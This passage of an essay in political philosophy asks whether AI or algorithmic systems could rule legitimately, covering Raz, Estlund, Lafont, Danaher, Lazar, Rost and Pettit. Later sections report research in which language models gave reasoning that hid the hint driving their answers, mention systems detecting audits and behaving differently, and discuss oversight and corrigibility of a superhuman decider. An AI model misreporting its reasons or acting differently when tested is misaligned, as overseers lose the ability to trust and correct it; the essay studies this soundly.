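A person gains from obeying a more reliable system only if its answer replaces her own judgement when they disagree, so she must sometimes do what seems wrong to her. Suppose she answers a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, the system answers correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Over 100 questions, they will disagree on about 34, and the system will be right on about 27 of those. If she obeys the system only when she agrees with it, she acts on her own judgement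 every time and stays at 70%.

Under pre-emption, an order replaces only reasons against doing what it requires, and only those that the authority was supposed to consider. People who must obey a law may still criticise it and campaign to change it. Within these limits, Raz accepts that a legitimate authority's orders can bind people even when the orders are mistaken. If people had to check every order for mistakes, they would be relying on their own judgement again.

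The two conditions don't require an authority to be human. Raz compares obeying an authority with relying on alarm clocks and speed limiters. A woman with diabetes might use software to set her insulin doses. If its record shows that it keeps her blood sugar safer than she could, and she doesn't mind who works out the dose, she has good reason to follow it even when a dose looks slightly odd. That reason doesn't apply when the right dose depends on facts the software wasn't designed to use. If she is about to run ten miles and the software has no way to detect this, she should use her own judgement.

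Raz cautions that people are not fully themselves if agents, automata or superiors make too many of their decisions, so a long series of sensible deferrals could add up to an unwise way of living. He also holds that nobody has authority unless the people subject to it could find out, with as much inquiry as the matter's importance justifies, that it meets the conditions. Rost observes that people then need to assess the authority's track record but not to understand its reasoning. For example, a patient can compare blood-sugar readings without knowing how the software works. Assessing the track record is much harder when nobody can tell a good result from a bad one without the system's help.

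### When a whole city must defer

The woman with diabetes defers only for herself and can stop when she likes, whereas a city that adopts a timetable imposes it on everyone. Raz's conditions hold or fail separately for each person and each matter, so the same order could bind one resident but not her neighbour. He expects many political authorities to have less authority than they claim.

The conditions also require knowing which reasons apply to a resident, since otherwise no one can tell whether the system helps her act on them. The public may be arguing about those very reasons. In the earlier plan with 40 winners and 60 losers, the plan's merit depended on how heavily losses should count, which a good forecasting record cannot settle. If losses should have a weight of 2, a loser who resists the plan may be making a moral mistake that the system could correct, but if the weight should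 be 3, the system is leading her into a moral mistake.

Raz also did not claim to settle when it is better to decide for oneself. He conceded that the independence condition mainly frames the moral problem of authority and does little to solve it. He thought the reasons on the two sides are sometimes incommensurable, which makes it indeterminate whether a person is subject to the authority. In another of his examples, somebody has to take charge at the scene of an accident because lives depend on coordination. School start times also need coordination, but a city has months to settle them, and its residents may care about doing so together.

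Several philosophers have concluded that Raz left out something specific to politics. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, holds that the soundness of democratic decisions cannot fully explain their authority. Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that Raz's normal justification thesis does not capture the conditions under which a democracy has legitimate authority. He also objects that a rational and expert dictator could satisfy the thesis. *The Limits of Razian Authority* treats this as a stronger criticism than Himma's complaint that Raz sets no limits on what an authority may order, since Raz does recognise some such limits.

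An instrumentalist might accept the dictator, so the example does not refute Raz by itself. But a person could meet both of Raz's conditions no matter how he came to power, and even if nobody could remove him.

### Finding the right expert

*Authority and Expertise* (Viehoff 2016) uses a similar idea of authority as a service to argue against rule by experts. An expert's orders help someone by compensating for her own unreliable judgement, but they cannot do so if she is just as unreliable at telling who the experts are.

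Suppose the person who is right 70% of the time finds the 90% expert with probability *q* and otherwise follows an impostor who is right half the time. She will be right with probability 0.9*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*), which is more than 70% only if *q* is above 50%. If the impostor is always wrong, *q* must be above 78%. Viehoff says that people must be more reliable at identifying the authority than at judging the matter itself, and usually quite a bit more. By this calculation, that requirement seems too strict where bad advisers do limited harm. Still, the benefit of deferring depends on people's skill at choosing an expert as well as on the expert's skill at deciding.

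Political authority also requires most people to obey the same source, so it is not enough for each person to have some expert worth obeying. People can usually agree on who has practical skills, just as drivers can recognise a good mechanic. But Viehoff argues that people can assess someone's moral track record only by their own considered moral views. Where those views differ, people will pick different experts, and no expert will have authority over the whole community. People can agree more easily about general qualities such as freedom from bias, but too many people have these qualities for them to single out one ruler.

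People might instead obey an expert for a reason unconnected with expertise, as young children obey their parents because they are their parents. The children benefit from their parents' better judgement without having to recognise it. Viehoff doubts that this would stay beneficial in politics. Power brings rewards, so people will acquire whatever feature gets them obeyed without bothering to become experts, and normally nobody will have both the power and the motive to correct the practice. An official AI system would raise the same worry. Every resident could identify it by the name the government gave it, but that name would stay the same if a later version were worse or a new administration changed the system's aims.

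This leaves experts a considerable role. Some offices have authority for reasons other than the holder's expertise, such as the need for coordination, and Viehoff thinks reliability can be one reason for choosing who fills them. Residents then benefit from a better office-holder even if they cannot tell that she is better. By the same reasoning, a public might have good grounds for giving software a job, although accuracy alone would not entitle the software to it.

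Viehoff's argument does not assume that people are equals. He says that even a society of slaveholders would have to accept the need to identify the expert. But the argument depends on facts about moral disagreement, as he acknowledges. It would lose force if people came to agree on whose moral judgement to trust.

### Who made you boss?

Estlund's objection would apply even if everyone could easily identify the experts. In *Democratic Authority*, he argues that inferring a right to rule from superior knowledge is a mistake, which he calls the *expert/boss fallacy*. A doctor may know exactly what a patient needs, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis, and Estlund denies that expertise automatically provides one.

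Estlund uses religion to show the problem with inferring authority from knowledge. Suppose one religion is true, including everything it implies about politics. Its followers then know better than others what the law should be. If knowledge conferred authority, they would be entitled to rule everyone else, including people who sincerely doubt that the religion is true. In a post for Cato Unbound, *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), Estlund makes the same point about economists.

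To explain what the fallacious argument is missing, Estlund proposes that the state may enforce its commands only if some justification for doing so is acceptable to all *qualified* points of view. When the justification appeals to expertise, both the standards the expert applies and the claim that she is an expert must be acceptable to all those points of view. Estlund uses this principle to test legitimacy, and says that only a weaker requirement applies to whether people have a duty to obey.

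Estlund leaves the list of qualified views open, but it excludes crazy and vicious views and includes many mistaken ones. Some critics have attacked the list as too narrow and others as too broad. Estlund answers that if every view counted, a racist could make equal voting rights illegitimate by rejecting the arguments for them. If only correct objections counted, he argues, atheists would have no complaint about coercion based on Catholic doctrine as long as the doctrine was true.

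The requirement must also pass its own test, because people use it in justifying coercion. Passing can't be enough, since any sect could pass a test that counted only its own members' objections. Estlund therefore thinks the requirement must be true as well as acceptable to the people it counts as qualified.

David Estlund conjectures that no ranking of citizens by political wisdom, which he calls an *invidious comparison*, could be acceptable to everyone with a qualified view. Qualified people disagree about what political wisdom requires, so at least one of them will always be able to doubt that a proposed group is wiser than the rest. She might grant that its members are better informed and still suspect them of biases that cancel the advantage.

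Qualified people also disagree about majority rule, so democracy might seem to fail the same test. Estlund replies that epistocracy needs an extra justification because unequal voting rights formally and permanently place some citizens under others, whereas under majority rule a person may lose one vote and win the next. If nobody can justify that unequal relationship to all qualified views, it should not exist. This explains why equal suffrage starts with an advantage. But majorities also coerce people, and Estlund accepts that majority rule must pass the acceptability test. If majority rule failed, the default would be no authority.

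It is also unclear how much the requirement rules out. Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Estlund on Epistocracy* that it does not block every kind of epistocratic argument. Landa and Pevnick (2019) claim that a well-functioning representative democracy produces epistocratic rule, by mechanisms that avoid the usual objections about disagreement and biased selection. Voters can elect capable people without first agreeing on a theory of who is wise, and can replace them later.

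Lippert-Rasmussen also gives his own reason for doubting that greater expertise always warrants greater power, which is that the available options may depend on who is choosing. If residents have better options than an expert would, their second-best choice could turn out better than the expert's best one.

### An expert with no class or party

Estlund had comparisons between citizens in mind, but an AI system is not a citizen and has no class or party of its own. A voter could accept its decisions without agreeing that her better-educated neighbours are wiser than she is, or putting herself under their authority. An AI system therefore avoids much of what is insulting about a list of experts, and perhaps the extra burden of justification that Estlund attaches to such a list.

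The general requirement remains, because the state would still use coercion to enforce the system's decisions. Qualified people would have to accept that the system was an expert, and whether they could reasonably refuse depends on the subject. If it had predicted crop failures better than any human agency for twenty years, with every forecast published in advance, someone who denied its skill would be ignoring the evidence. Estlund's objection would be much weaker in the earlier famine case, where the only open question was which relief plan would work.

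With school hours, by contrast, a parent who gives losses a weight of 3 can reasonably deny that a system using a weight of 2 is an expert on what her family should give up, however good its forecasts are. Having no party affiliation doesn't make the system more of an expert on this, because a weight of 2 is equally open to dispute whoever applies it.

People also chose that weight, or the data and training from which the system derived it. If their choice settles the matter for everyone else, the comparison between citizens returns but is harder to notice.

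Designers might try to avoid choosing the weights themselves by having the system combine the weights that each citizen favours. But in the earlier survey example, the average weight supported the plan and the median weight defeated it, so the designers would still have to choose a method of combining them. If the public voted on the method, the system would be helping to carry out a public decision rather than overriding one.

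### Equal say

Even if every qualified person recognised the system's expertise, some philosophers would object that imposing its decision fails to treat people as equals. Thomas Christiano developed one of the best-known versions of this objection in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). He begins by claiming that a society should advance its members' interests equally. He adds that it must do so *publicly*, in a way they can see for themselves, because everyone's judgement is fallible and tends to favour interests like their own.

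People disagree about which laws treat them equally, so a law's content alone cannot show everyone that they are being treated equally. But they can see whether each person has an equal say in settling the disagreement. Someone who overrides the result puts her own judgement above theirs and gives them reason to think that their interests count for less. Rost points out that a very capable AI might treat citizens as equals without their being able to tell, and on Christiano's view, equal treatment that people cannot recognise is not enough.

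The argument is least convincing when a vote would cause a disaster. If an assembly is about to choose a relief plan under which 10,000 people will starve, the respect expressed by an equal vote hardly seems to outweigh their lives. Christiano holds that an assembly loses its authority if, for example, it takes away some citizens' votes or basic liberties, because it then publicly denies the equality on which that authority rests. But an assembly that chooses the worse relief plan through an honest mistake about crops has not denied anyone's equality in that way. Justifying an exception here requires giving weight to the outcome itself.

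The exception could stay small. If public equality is a very strong reason but not an absolute one, it could allow an override to prevent mass starvation but forbid one that only saved a city money on buses. Someone would still have to decide when the stakes were high enough, and planners tend to favor their own plans.

A different objection is that actual democracies do not give people an equal say. Boston's process probably did not, since its committee was appointed and poorer families were under-represented. Overriding such a process destroys less equality than Christiano's argument assumes, and might even help poorer families if the system gave their interests more weight than officials did.

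But counting people's interests doesn't give them a say, and the override would leave poorer parents with even less say than before. Whoever commissioned and configured the system would gain the influence that residents lost. The uneven response to Boston's survey was a good reason to ask the parents who were missing, but not to stop asking anyone.

In *Rule Over None* (2014) and *The Pecking Order* (2023), Niko Kolodny argues that people have a claim not to be the social inferiors of others, as servants are of a master or lower castes are of higher ones. Having less power and authority than another person is an important part of being that person's inferior. Political decisions are final and the state enforces them, so unequal influence over them can create an especially serious hierarchy. In his view, democracy helps prevent this by giving citizens equal opportunities for influence.

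A machine probably could not be anyone's superior in this sense. Storms shape people's lives without outranking them, and an automated decider might be more like a storm than a master. If nobody could influence its decisions, everyone would have equal influence over them, namely none. Estlund makes a related argument against the view that democracy is valuable only because it is fair. If that were true, a government could replace elections with coin flips, which give everyone an equal chance of changing the result because nobody has any.

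So a machine that no person controlled might escape Kolodny's objection altogether. But officials buy existing public systems, set their aims, approve updates and can turn them off, which gives them power over the outcome that residents lack. Officials could give up that power by making the system impossible to alter, but then nobody could correct its mistakes, and the republican philosopher Philip Pettit's worry about uncontrolled power would become more pressing.

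### Blind deference

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2019), Cristina Lafont describes self-government as not being forced to obey laws that one cannot accept, on reflection, as at least reasonable. Citizens can't study every issue, so they must often rely on other people's judgement. Lafont objects to *blind deference*, in which citizens have to accept whatever others decide without a chance to reflect on it and contest it. Her objection applies even if no one is above anyone else. She finds blind deference in proposals to defer to majorities, experts, or small panels of randomly selected citizens. These proposals are shortcuts because they try to reach decisions without first convincing the people who must obey them.

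Nardine Alnemr extends the criticism to algorithms. The *algocratic shortcut* resembles rule by experts, except that its supporters can present software as neutral and free of human bias, which makes people less likely to ask which values it applies. Alnemr also argues that a government that already has data on its citizens has less reason to listen to what they say about their own lives.

British attempts to consult the public about AI show how one shortcut around public deliberation can lead to another. In 2018 the Royal Society for the encouragement of Arts, Manufactures and Commerce held a citizens' jury of 25 to 29 people, commissioned by the AI company DeepMind. Two further juries, with 36 members in total, met in Coventry and Manchester in February 2019. Jurors wanted explanations for automated decisions, as they would expect from a human decision-maker. But the organisers of the 2019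 juries had framed the question as a trade-off between transparency and performance. Alnemr objects that experts set the question and a few dozen people answered it for everyone else, while the wider public never decided whether algorithms should make such decisions at all.

Alnemr finds a similar gap in the European Union's data protection law. The law lets individuals challenge some fully automated decisions about themselves, but it doesn't require a government to justify automating an area of public life.

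Robert Goodin has replied to Lafont that blind deference comes in degrees and that one should judge an arrangement by how much it requires. This seems right. Few people who cross a bridge have checked the engineers' calculations, and voters who lose a referendum must still live with the result. An automated timetable that residents could inspect, challenge and reverse might require less blind deference than a majority vote that closed the question for ten years. Lafont also accepts some reliance on others, so her argument is strongest against a system whose decisions are final.

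Lafont says people govern themselves when they live under laws they could accept as reasonable, but a benevolent system might find such laws more often than a majority does. Majorities have imposed many laws that minorities could not have accepted. Lafont can answer that citizens must have a real opportunity to ask for reasons and reject bad ones, and Alnemr insists that the decision to automate must also be theirs. Both answers depend on officials being able to explain the system's decisions. If they cannot explain why a child's school has to start at 7:15, a parent gains little from being allowed to question the timetable.

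## Reasons that citizens can follow

An official could give three different answers to a parent who asks why her child's school has to start at 7:15. He could tell her the purpose of the timetable, which is to let teenagers sleep later without buying more buses. He could show her the factors in the calculation and their weights, so that she could see how much a seven-year-old's settled routine counted against an hour of a teenager's sleep. Or he could give her a record of every step the software took. She needs the factors and weights to object to the decision, because the purpose gives her little to dispute and the full record would be too long to read.

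On many theories of legitimacy, the state owes her an answer like this. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls argued that political power is legitimate only when it follows a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. Officials must therefore justify coercion by reasons that those subject to it can understand and could accept, a requirement called *public reason*. Estlund's demand that a justification be acceptable to all qualified points of view presupposes something similar, since nobody can accept a justification she cannot understand. Jürgen Habermas focused on how laws are made, and held that legitimate law must come from communication among free and equal citizens. Rost thinks a superintelligent decider would fail the test of public reason because citizens might not understand its justifications, and would fail Habermas's test because it would not belong to the community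 whose members discuss the law.

These theories rest on the idea that a person who doesn't know why the state is forcing her can submit or resist, but can't agree or point out a mistake. An instrumentalist would care about the mistakes, because officials who never hear about them will go on making them, but would not object in principle to an unexplained decision from a reliably correct source.

### The threat of algocracy

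Danaher turns the demand for understanding into an argument about algorithms in government:

1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and comprehend them.
2. Increasing reliance on algocratic systems limits people's scope for doing either.
3. Reliance on these systems is therefore a threat to legitimate decision-making.

He separates this from the more familiar worry that governments collect personal data in secret. A tax authority could protect everyone's privacy and still choose whom to audit in a way that nobody understood.

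His example is an Amazon warehouse, where an algorithm puts each new product wherever there is free shelf space, so very different items end up side by side. The warehouse wastes less and moves its stock faster, but workers can find things only if the software plots their route. They know what the system is for and roughly how it works, yet no person could keep track of it. Danaher fears that governments will also begin with systems that are fairly easy to follow and add to them until no one can understand them.

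Danaher says that taxpayers are not respected as moral equals if they know only that an algorithm picks out the people most likely to be evading tax. They must also be able to scrutinise the factors that make the system work, although they don't need a very detailed account of it. He sees several obstacles to meeting even this standard. Companies and governments keep code secret, for commercial reasons or to stop people from gaming it. Machine-learning systems derive their own rules from data, and programmers often cannot tell why a system produces a particular output. Programmers also build new algorithms on top of old ones, so a result may depend on a network of algorithms that would take far too long to untangle.

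Rost distinguishes *opacity*, where people cannot inspect the reasoning because they lack access or tools, from *incomprehensibility*, where they could not follow it even with full access. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, provided they received warnings about its limitations. Although COMPAS is a simple statistical model, outsiders could not examine it because its developer claimed trade secrecy. A change in the law could remove that kind of opacity, but not incomprehensibility.

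The second premise is much more plausible for machine learning than for software like Boston's. The software's search for a timetable was too long for anyone to follow, but the district could have published the aims and weights that a parent needed to dispute the result. Whether an algorithm reduces public understanding also depends partly on what it replaces, and the old hours were arguably harder to explain, since most were left over from 1990.

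### Keeping the systems and the understanding

If algorithms threaten legitimacy, people could refuse to use them, and the writer Evgeny Morozov has urged citizens to sabotage such systems. Danaher doubts that this is practical, because data-gathering technology is everywhere and people have mostly stopped noticing it. He also doubts that it is desirable, because algorithms can help an understaffed tax authority find evasion that would otherwise drain public services, and can make electricity grids work better with renewable power.

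Automation could make some procedures fairer. Tal Zarsky, a legal scholar, argues that it can protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias. He suspects that some of the unease about algorithms comes from a privileged majority that prefers human profilers because it expects them to be biased in its favour. Danaher doesn't endorse this argument, because programmers can write their own biases into code, but he thinks conscientious design could reduce the problem.

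He holds a mixed view of legitimacy, so he has to weigh these benefits against the loss of understanding. His argument therefore shows that a system's opacity counts against its legitimacy, but leaves open whether the benefits sometimes outweigh this. He considers four ways to keep the benefits without the loss of legitimacy.

The most familiar safeguard is to have a person review the algorithm's decisions, which European data protection law already required in some cases when Danaher wrote. But a reviewer can do little if the reasoning is incomprehensible. If only specialists can follow it, citizens and courts will have to take the specialists' word for what it means, and rule by experts will replace rule by algorithm. Danaher accepts that people already depend on experts for many public decisions, but he regards this dependence as a compromise to overcome if possible, and he fears that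 data mining will widen the gap between experts and everyone else.

He may be setting the standard too high. Citizens who can't check an expert's report can still hire a rival expert and ask about the points where the two disagree. Human review is more valuable if the reviewers don't all work for the agency that bought the software.

Danaher earlier argued for using drugs or brain implants to improve citizens' reasoning. He now thinks that modest improvements would bring more people up to the level of the cleverest humans but would not help anyone follow a system that handles billions of data points. The improvements might do more if combined with review. If the law permitted only systems that the best human minds could understand, and everyone could reach that level, citizens could follow both the algorithms and the experts. However, nobody has the necessary technology, it would have to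 be available to people who aren't wealthy, and people would still have to learn how the systems worked.

A cheaper proposal is *sousveillance*, or watching from below, in which citizens use cameras and other recording devices to monitor the authorities. A recording can prove what an official did, but it cannot show why an algorithm ranked one taxpayer above another.

The last proposal is to give every citizen her own algorithm, a software assistant that could help her understand the systems that affect her. Danaher objects that the owners of large datasets would still have a great advantage over her and that she would depend on whoever designed the assistant. He also points to chess teams that pair humans with computers. Being a top player could be a disadvantage in these teams because top players were too inclined to second-guess the computer, so an assistant might likewise help its user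 most when she stopped trying to understand.

Some philosophers believe that a person's tools can become part of her mind, in which case the assistant's understanding might count as hers. Danaher replies that somebody who uses a calculator has no conscious understanding of the operations it performs, and that taking part legitimately in public decisions requires such understanding. Merging human minds with the machines might provide it, but this is highly speculative. He is also unsure that individual moral agents would still exist after a merger, and their participation was the reason for worrying about algorithms.

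Language models have since made the separate assistant the most realistic of these ideas. A resident can now ask one to explain a regulation or a page of published code, without building anything herself. Such an assistant could help a great deal with public rules that are merely long or technical. But it cannot reveal weights that an agency keeps secret, and the resident still has to trust the company that made it.

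### Who owes the explanation

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (Volkov, 2025) argues that Danaher oversimplifies the connection between opacity and illegitimacy. In Volkov's view, opacity can make a government illegitimate, but only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of obligations to the public. Algorithmic deciders don't seem to be bound by these rights and obligations in the relevant sense. Volkov concludes that standards developed for human government apply less strongly to them, and that critics of algocracy must find new grounds for calling it illegitimate.

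A benefits officer who refuses to tell an applicant why she rejected his claim wrongs him, because she could explain and owes him an explanation. A program that rejects the claim can't wrong him in this way if it has no obligations to anyone, but the agency that chose to use it does have obligations. Volkov's argument is therefore strongest against a system that governs with no person or institution behind it, which is not how public authorities currently use algorithms.

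Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that the duty to explain falls on the people who exercise power through the system. He proposes a *publicity requirement*, under which reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine that those who govern them do so legitimately and with proper authority. In one of his examples, a town appoints 100 litter constables by a secret random draw and keeps no record of the result. One of them orders a resident to pick up litter she did not drop. She cannot tell a real constable from an impostor, so Lazar thinks the town has failed to give its constables any authority.

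This makes explanation a duty to the whole public, not only to the person a decision affects. If a court exceeds its powers in rightly convicting a defendant, the defendant may have no complaint about the verdict, but everyone else has reason to object. Lazar also connects explanation with self-government. A person who makes every choice by horoscope, and happens to do well, governs her life less than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they were right. He thinks a community that relies on models it cannot understand similarly governs itself less.

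The requirement doesn't demand a detailed technical account of a model. In Lazar's view, officials should be able to explain:

- which rules the system applied, and what data it learned from;
- whether it would have decided differently if a morally irrelevant fact, such as the person's race, had been different;
- whether a tiny change in the data, or another model that performed equally well, would have reversed the result;
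- who made the choices behind the system, and how their authority traces back to the public.

A competent citizen could use much of this without knowing any machine learning, but some of it is hard to establish. A model can infer race from other information, so changing only the recorded race may show very little about whether race affected the result.

Patients often prefer a treatment that works to one that doctors can explain, but Lazar argues that medicine has special features, so we can't assume that citizens would feel the same about public decisions. Researchers can test treatments in controlled trials, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to recover. When a judge detains a defendant because an algorithm predicts that he would be rearrested if released, nobody will ever learn whether the prediction was right. The woman in the earlier example who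 follows her insulin software can rely on evidence that this defendant lacks.

People are often poor at explaining their own decisions too. Lazar answers that an institution can show what procedure it followed, what evidence it used and whether it treated similar cases alike, even if no one knows what an official was thinking.

These requirements mainly concern whole systems of decision-making, but an applicant may also want to know why she in particular was refused. Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari, whose work *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) draws on, hold that public authorities must connect each outcome to the relevant facts and rules in a way that is accessible to those affected. The police may fine a driver because they measured her speed, but not because many people with her model of car drive too fast. If a system refuses an applicant a benefit because she resembles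 people who cheated in the past, that is much like fining a driver because of her model of car.

The three theorists don't ask for reasons at every step. A police officer cannot say how she recognises the face on a driving licence, so no explanation is lost if a camera does it instead. They also allow public authorities to use partly opaque systems if the decision to introduce them was public and reasoned, and if people can appeal to a non-automated procedure. This makes the opening demand easier to meet, but it also makes the appeal more important, because that may be the only place where an applicant hears a reason about her own case.

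Abiri, who is writing about perceived legitimacy, believes that a perfectly benevolent AI system could still face a political crisis if people did not recognise its right to govern. Social media companies, for instance, gave far more people the means to speak and organise, but still faced widespread anger over who had given them the right to set the rules. Where explaining every decision isn't feasible, he recommends publishing what a system tries to do and what it will not do, sending short letters that give reasons when the consequences are serious, and offering a predictable way to have a decision reconsidered. It is especially important that these letters be true because they might well make people more willing to accept a decision.

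### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A language model could fluently write those letters itself, whether or not they described what had driven the decision. Researchers tested this in 2025 by adding hints about the answers to questions they gave models. The models often switched to the hinted answer, then gave reasoning that never mentioned the hint. Other researchers looked inside a model as it added two numbers and found that it used a method quite unlike the schoolbook one it described when asked.

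Written reasoning still has some value as evidence. When a model cannot do a task without working through it in writing, the text has to contain at least part of what produced the answer. Tools for examining a model's internals are improving, but Rost notes that they identify individual features and don't yet explain whole decisions. For now, an AI system's account of its own reasons needs checking, as would that of an official with an interest in the case.

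An auditor can do part of this checking without relying on the system's account. Suppose an agency tells 200 people that it refused them a benefit because their income was over the limit. The auditor lowers the income in each file to below the limit, changes nothing else, and runs the system again. If the system still refuses 190 of them, the explanation those people received was at best incomplete. Tests like this can find only the influences that somebody thinks to look for. They would also mislead the auditor if the system detected them and behaved differently.

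How much this matters depends on the decision. When software proposes a timetable that needs fewer buses, people can count the buses, and it makes little difference how the software found it. But someone who loses a benefit, even if her income was over the limit, has a complaint if the system picked her out because of her neighbourhood and overlooked people elsewhere with the same income. Lazar distinguishes justifying a decision from explaining how it came about. A good justification can be enough for the timetable, but the benefit decision also needs an explanation.

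### When the decider outstrips its overseers

In the cases so far, the overseers could test the system, or at least find an expert who could. In a 2026 preprint, Rost considers what happens when no person or institution can. The preprint is a conceptual analysis with no experiments, and Rost, its only author, directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI. He claims that theories of government have always assumed *cognitive comparability*, meaning that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds.

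To test them without that assumption, he imagines an AI system far more capable than any human institution across a broad range of public matters. It has authority over one defined area, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. People can suspend or dissolve it, and its authority lapses unless they renew it. The system at least tries to do its job, so any failures are not due to hostile aims. He then judges the arrangement on six dimensions taken from political theory and AI safety research.

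| Dimension | What the arrangement must offer | Result under a radical gap in capability |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A defensible basis for its authority | Structural failure that calls for new theory |
| Accountability | Openness, answers to an overseer, and sanctions | Failure that technical progress might remove |
| Corrigibility | A way for people to correct the system or shut it down | Failure that technical progress might remove, though this is contested |
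| Non-domination | Effective means of contesting its power | Structural failure that calls for new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Decisions at the lowest level that can make them effectively | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Institutional resilience | Limits on the damage when something goes wrong | Structural failure that better design might fix |

Four of the six failures are structural, meaning they would persist no matter how the system was built. Subsidiarity would fail, for example, because legislatures that saw the system perform well would keep giving it new tasks. Each transfer could be democratic, but together they would leave little for people to govern. Several AI systems that checked one another might avoid the single point of failure that makes the arrangement fragile. But Rost thinks better design cannot solve the problems of public reason and domination, because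 existing theories don't define justification or contestation for cases where citizens can't follow the decider's reasoning.

Rost counts failure on any one dimension as enough to reject a proposal, but admits that existing institutions don't fully satisfy all six. The severity of the failures is therefore more informative than their number. Critics might also object that a framework built from democratic theory was bound to reject a superhuman ruler. Rost replies that the framework gives varied results for existing institutions. For instance, central banks do quite well on accountability, and the European Union does less well on non-domination. This variety shows that the framework can distinguish between human institutions, but not that his imagined system could ever have passed, since he defined that system by the same gap that he says causes the failures.

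His most original claim is that checks which normally work separately would fail together. A central bank may say little about its reasoning, but legislators can still question its governor and replace her. Under a radical gap, neither openness nor questioning would help, because people could not understand what they saw or evaluate the answers they got. Legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would then all weaken, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge the system for themselves.

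To see why this would be serious, suppose each of three checks misses a harmful decision 20% of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it in 0.8% of cases (0.2³). If they all rely on the same panel of experts and fail exactly when the panel does, all three miss it in 20% of cases, and adding a fourth check that relies on the panel would not reduce that rate.

Some checks, however, need less understanding than others. A court could tell that a system with authority over one treaty had issued orders about another, even if the court couldn't understand any of the system's forecasts. An expiry date also takes effect whether or not anyone understands the system, although people would then have to decide whether to renew its authority. Whether enough of these checks would survive depends partly on how institutions behave, which Rost's analysis cannot establish.

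### Finding a good decision and checking it

Rost's most important assumption is that a superior decider will normally be incomprehensible. He reasons that a system whose advantage comes from mental operations humans cannot perform would lose that advantage if it had to reason in ways they could follow. That is true of such a system, but a decider can also be superior because it is faster, remembers more, or tries far more options.

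A decision can be very hard to find and still be easy to check. If a city has 100 schools and three possible start times, there are 3¹⁰⁰ possible timetables, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, and nobody could compare them all. But the 100 schools form only 4,950 pairs. With a published table of the cost of each pair, as in the Boston method, a clerk could add up 4,950 numbers and see whether a proposed timetable costs less than the present one. This would not prove that the timetable was the best possible, but the argument for override requires only a better result than the one the public chose. The clerk would have to trust the costs in the table, and parents could still dispute the weights, but neither problem comes from the superhuman search.

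Rost also moves too quickly from how a system reaches a decision to the reasons others can give for it. A mathematician may find a theorem through an insight she can't describe, and her colleagues accept it because they can check the proof. Similarly, a system might reach a policy by incomprehensible steps and then offer an argument for it that citizens could examine. This would largely satisfy Rawls, who was concerned with whether people could justify the use of power to one another.

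Reasons that citizens can follow would not be enough if the system were much better at arguing than citizens were at finding flaws. An argument can leave out the fact that would change people's minds even if every statement in it is true and easy to follow. Opponents with their own experts and software might discover the omission, but only if they had access to the relevant information and time to use it.

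Other decisions don't come with an argument that anyone could check. A system might recommend a reform because of a pattern across millions of records that no one can express as a rule. If it makes many similar forecasts that can soon be checked against outcomes, its record can partly replace an explanation. Rost suggests limiting such a system to areas where people can judge it by its results. He also grants that the failure of public reason would become a technical problem if better tools showed that the reasoning was merely opaque.

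The difficulty is greatest for a single decision with distant effects. Suppose a system predicts that a popular pension law will lead to a collapse in thirty years. It has made no similar forecasts that can be checked yet, and no economist who has examined its reasoning can understand it. The system may be right, but an official who blocked the law on its advice could tell the public only that it had been right about other things.

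## Freedom under a benevolent decider

Even if an automated system could explain every decision to everyone's satisfaction, people living under it might still object that they could not stop it. Republican philosophers, who take their name from the Roman republic, treat this as an objection about freedom. In their view, people are unfree under a decider they cannot control, even if it has never made anyone worse off.

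### The kindly master

Philip Pettit, a leading figure in this tradition, told Persuasion in an interview that to the Romans, freedom meant having no boss. Their standard illustration was a slave with a kind and gentle master. If freedom only means that nobody interferes with you, a slave whose master lets her do as she likes is free. Republicans say she is unfree because she does everything by his permission, which he could refuse even if he never does.

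Her condition is *domination*, which means being subject to another's uncontrolled power to interfere, whether or not the other ever uses it. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) defines interference broadly to include removing one of a person's options, penalizing it, misrepresenting it to her, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Domination requires an agent, either a person or a group such as a company or a state, that can interfere intentionally, so a flood that closes a school does not dominate anyone. The people affected must also lack control over how the agent uses its power.

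Pettit gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government. At election time the employer lets her say what she likes, and she does, but what she may say still depends on the employer's will. This holds even if she doesn't know about the employer's power. The employer does have to know about it, because Pettit thinks people who don't know they have the means to interfere aren't really able to.

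Pettit is most concerned about this kind of power when it affects the *basic liberties*, the choices that matter most for living well in a particular society, such as managing one's own affairs, speaking, moving house and making contracts. He suggests that people are secure enough in these choices if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. An official who could impose only trivial penalties would pass this *eyeball test*, but one who could change school hours at will might fail it, because parents who cannot predict when the school day ends may struggle to keep a job.

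The test applies to people who like a decision as well as to those who don't. In the earlier plan with 40 winners and 60 losers, nobody would be free if the planner could impose the plan and no one could challenge it. Even the winners would have what they wanted only as long as the planner kept choosing it.

An instrumentalist will ask what harm an unused power does. Suppose two families each have a 1% chance of losing a school place next year, one because the building might flood and the other because an official might give the place to a friend. On Pettit's account, both families have the same reason to worry about losing the place, but the second can also complain that someone has power over them. That complaint would remain even if the official became much less likely to act. Part of this complaint is easy to explain, because the second family has reason to keep the official happy. Flattery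 has no effect on a timetable program, so if having to curry favour is the main harm, a benevolent machine might be less objectionable than a benevolent official.

Pettit's account also doesn't settle how much freedom people should give up to avoid a disaster. Someone facing famine might reasonably accept a season under a relief agency she could not control, but she would still be trading some freedom for food.

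### How a state can govern without dominating

A state has far more power than an employer, and people can hardly avoid it. They also need it, since without laws the strong would dominate the weak. Pettit's *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* compares three accounts that base a state's legitimacy on the will of those involved, and argues that only control by citizens ensures that the state does not dominate them.

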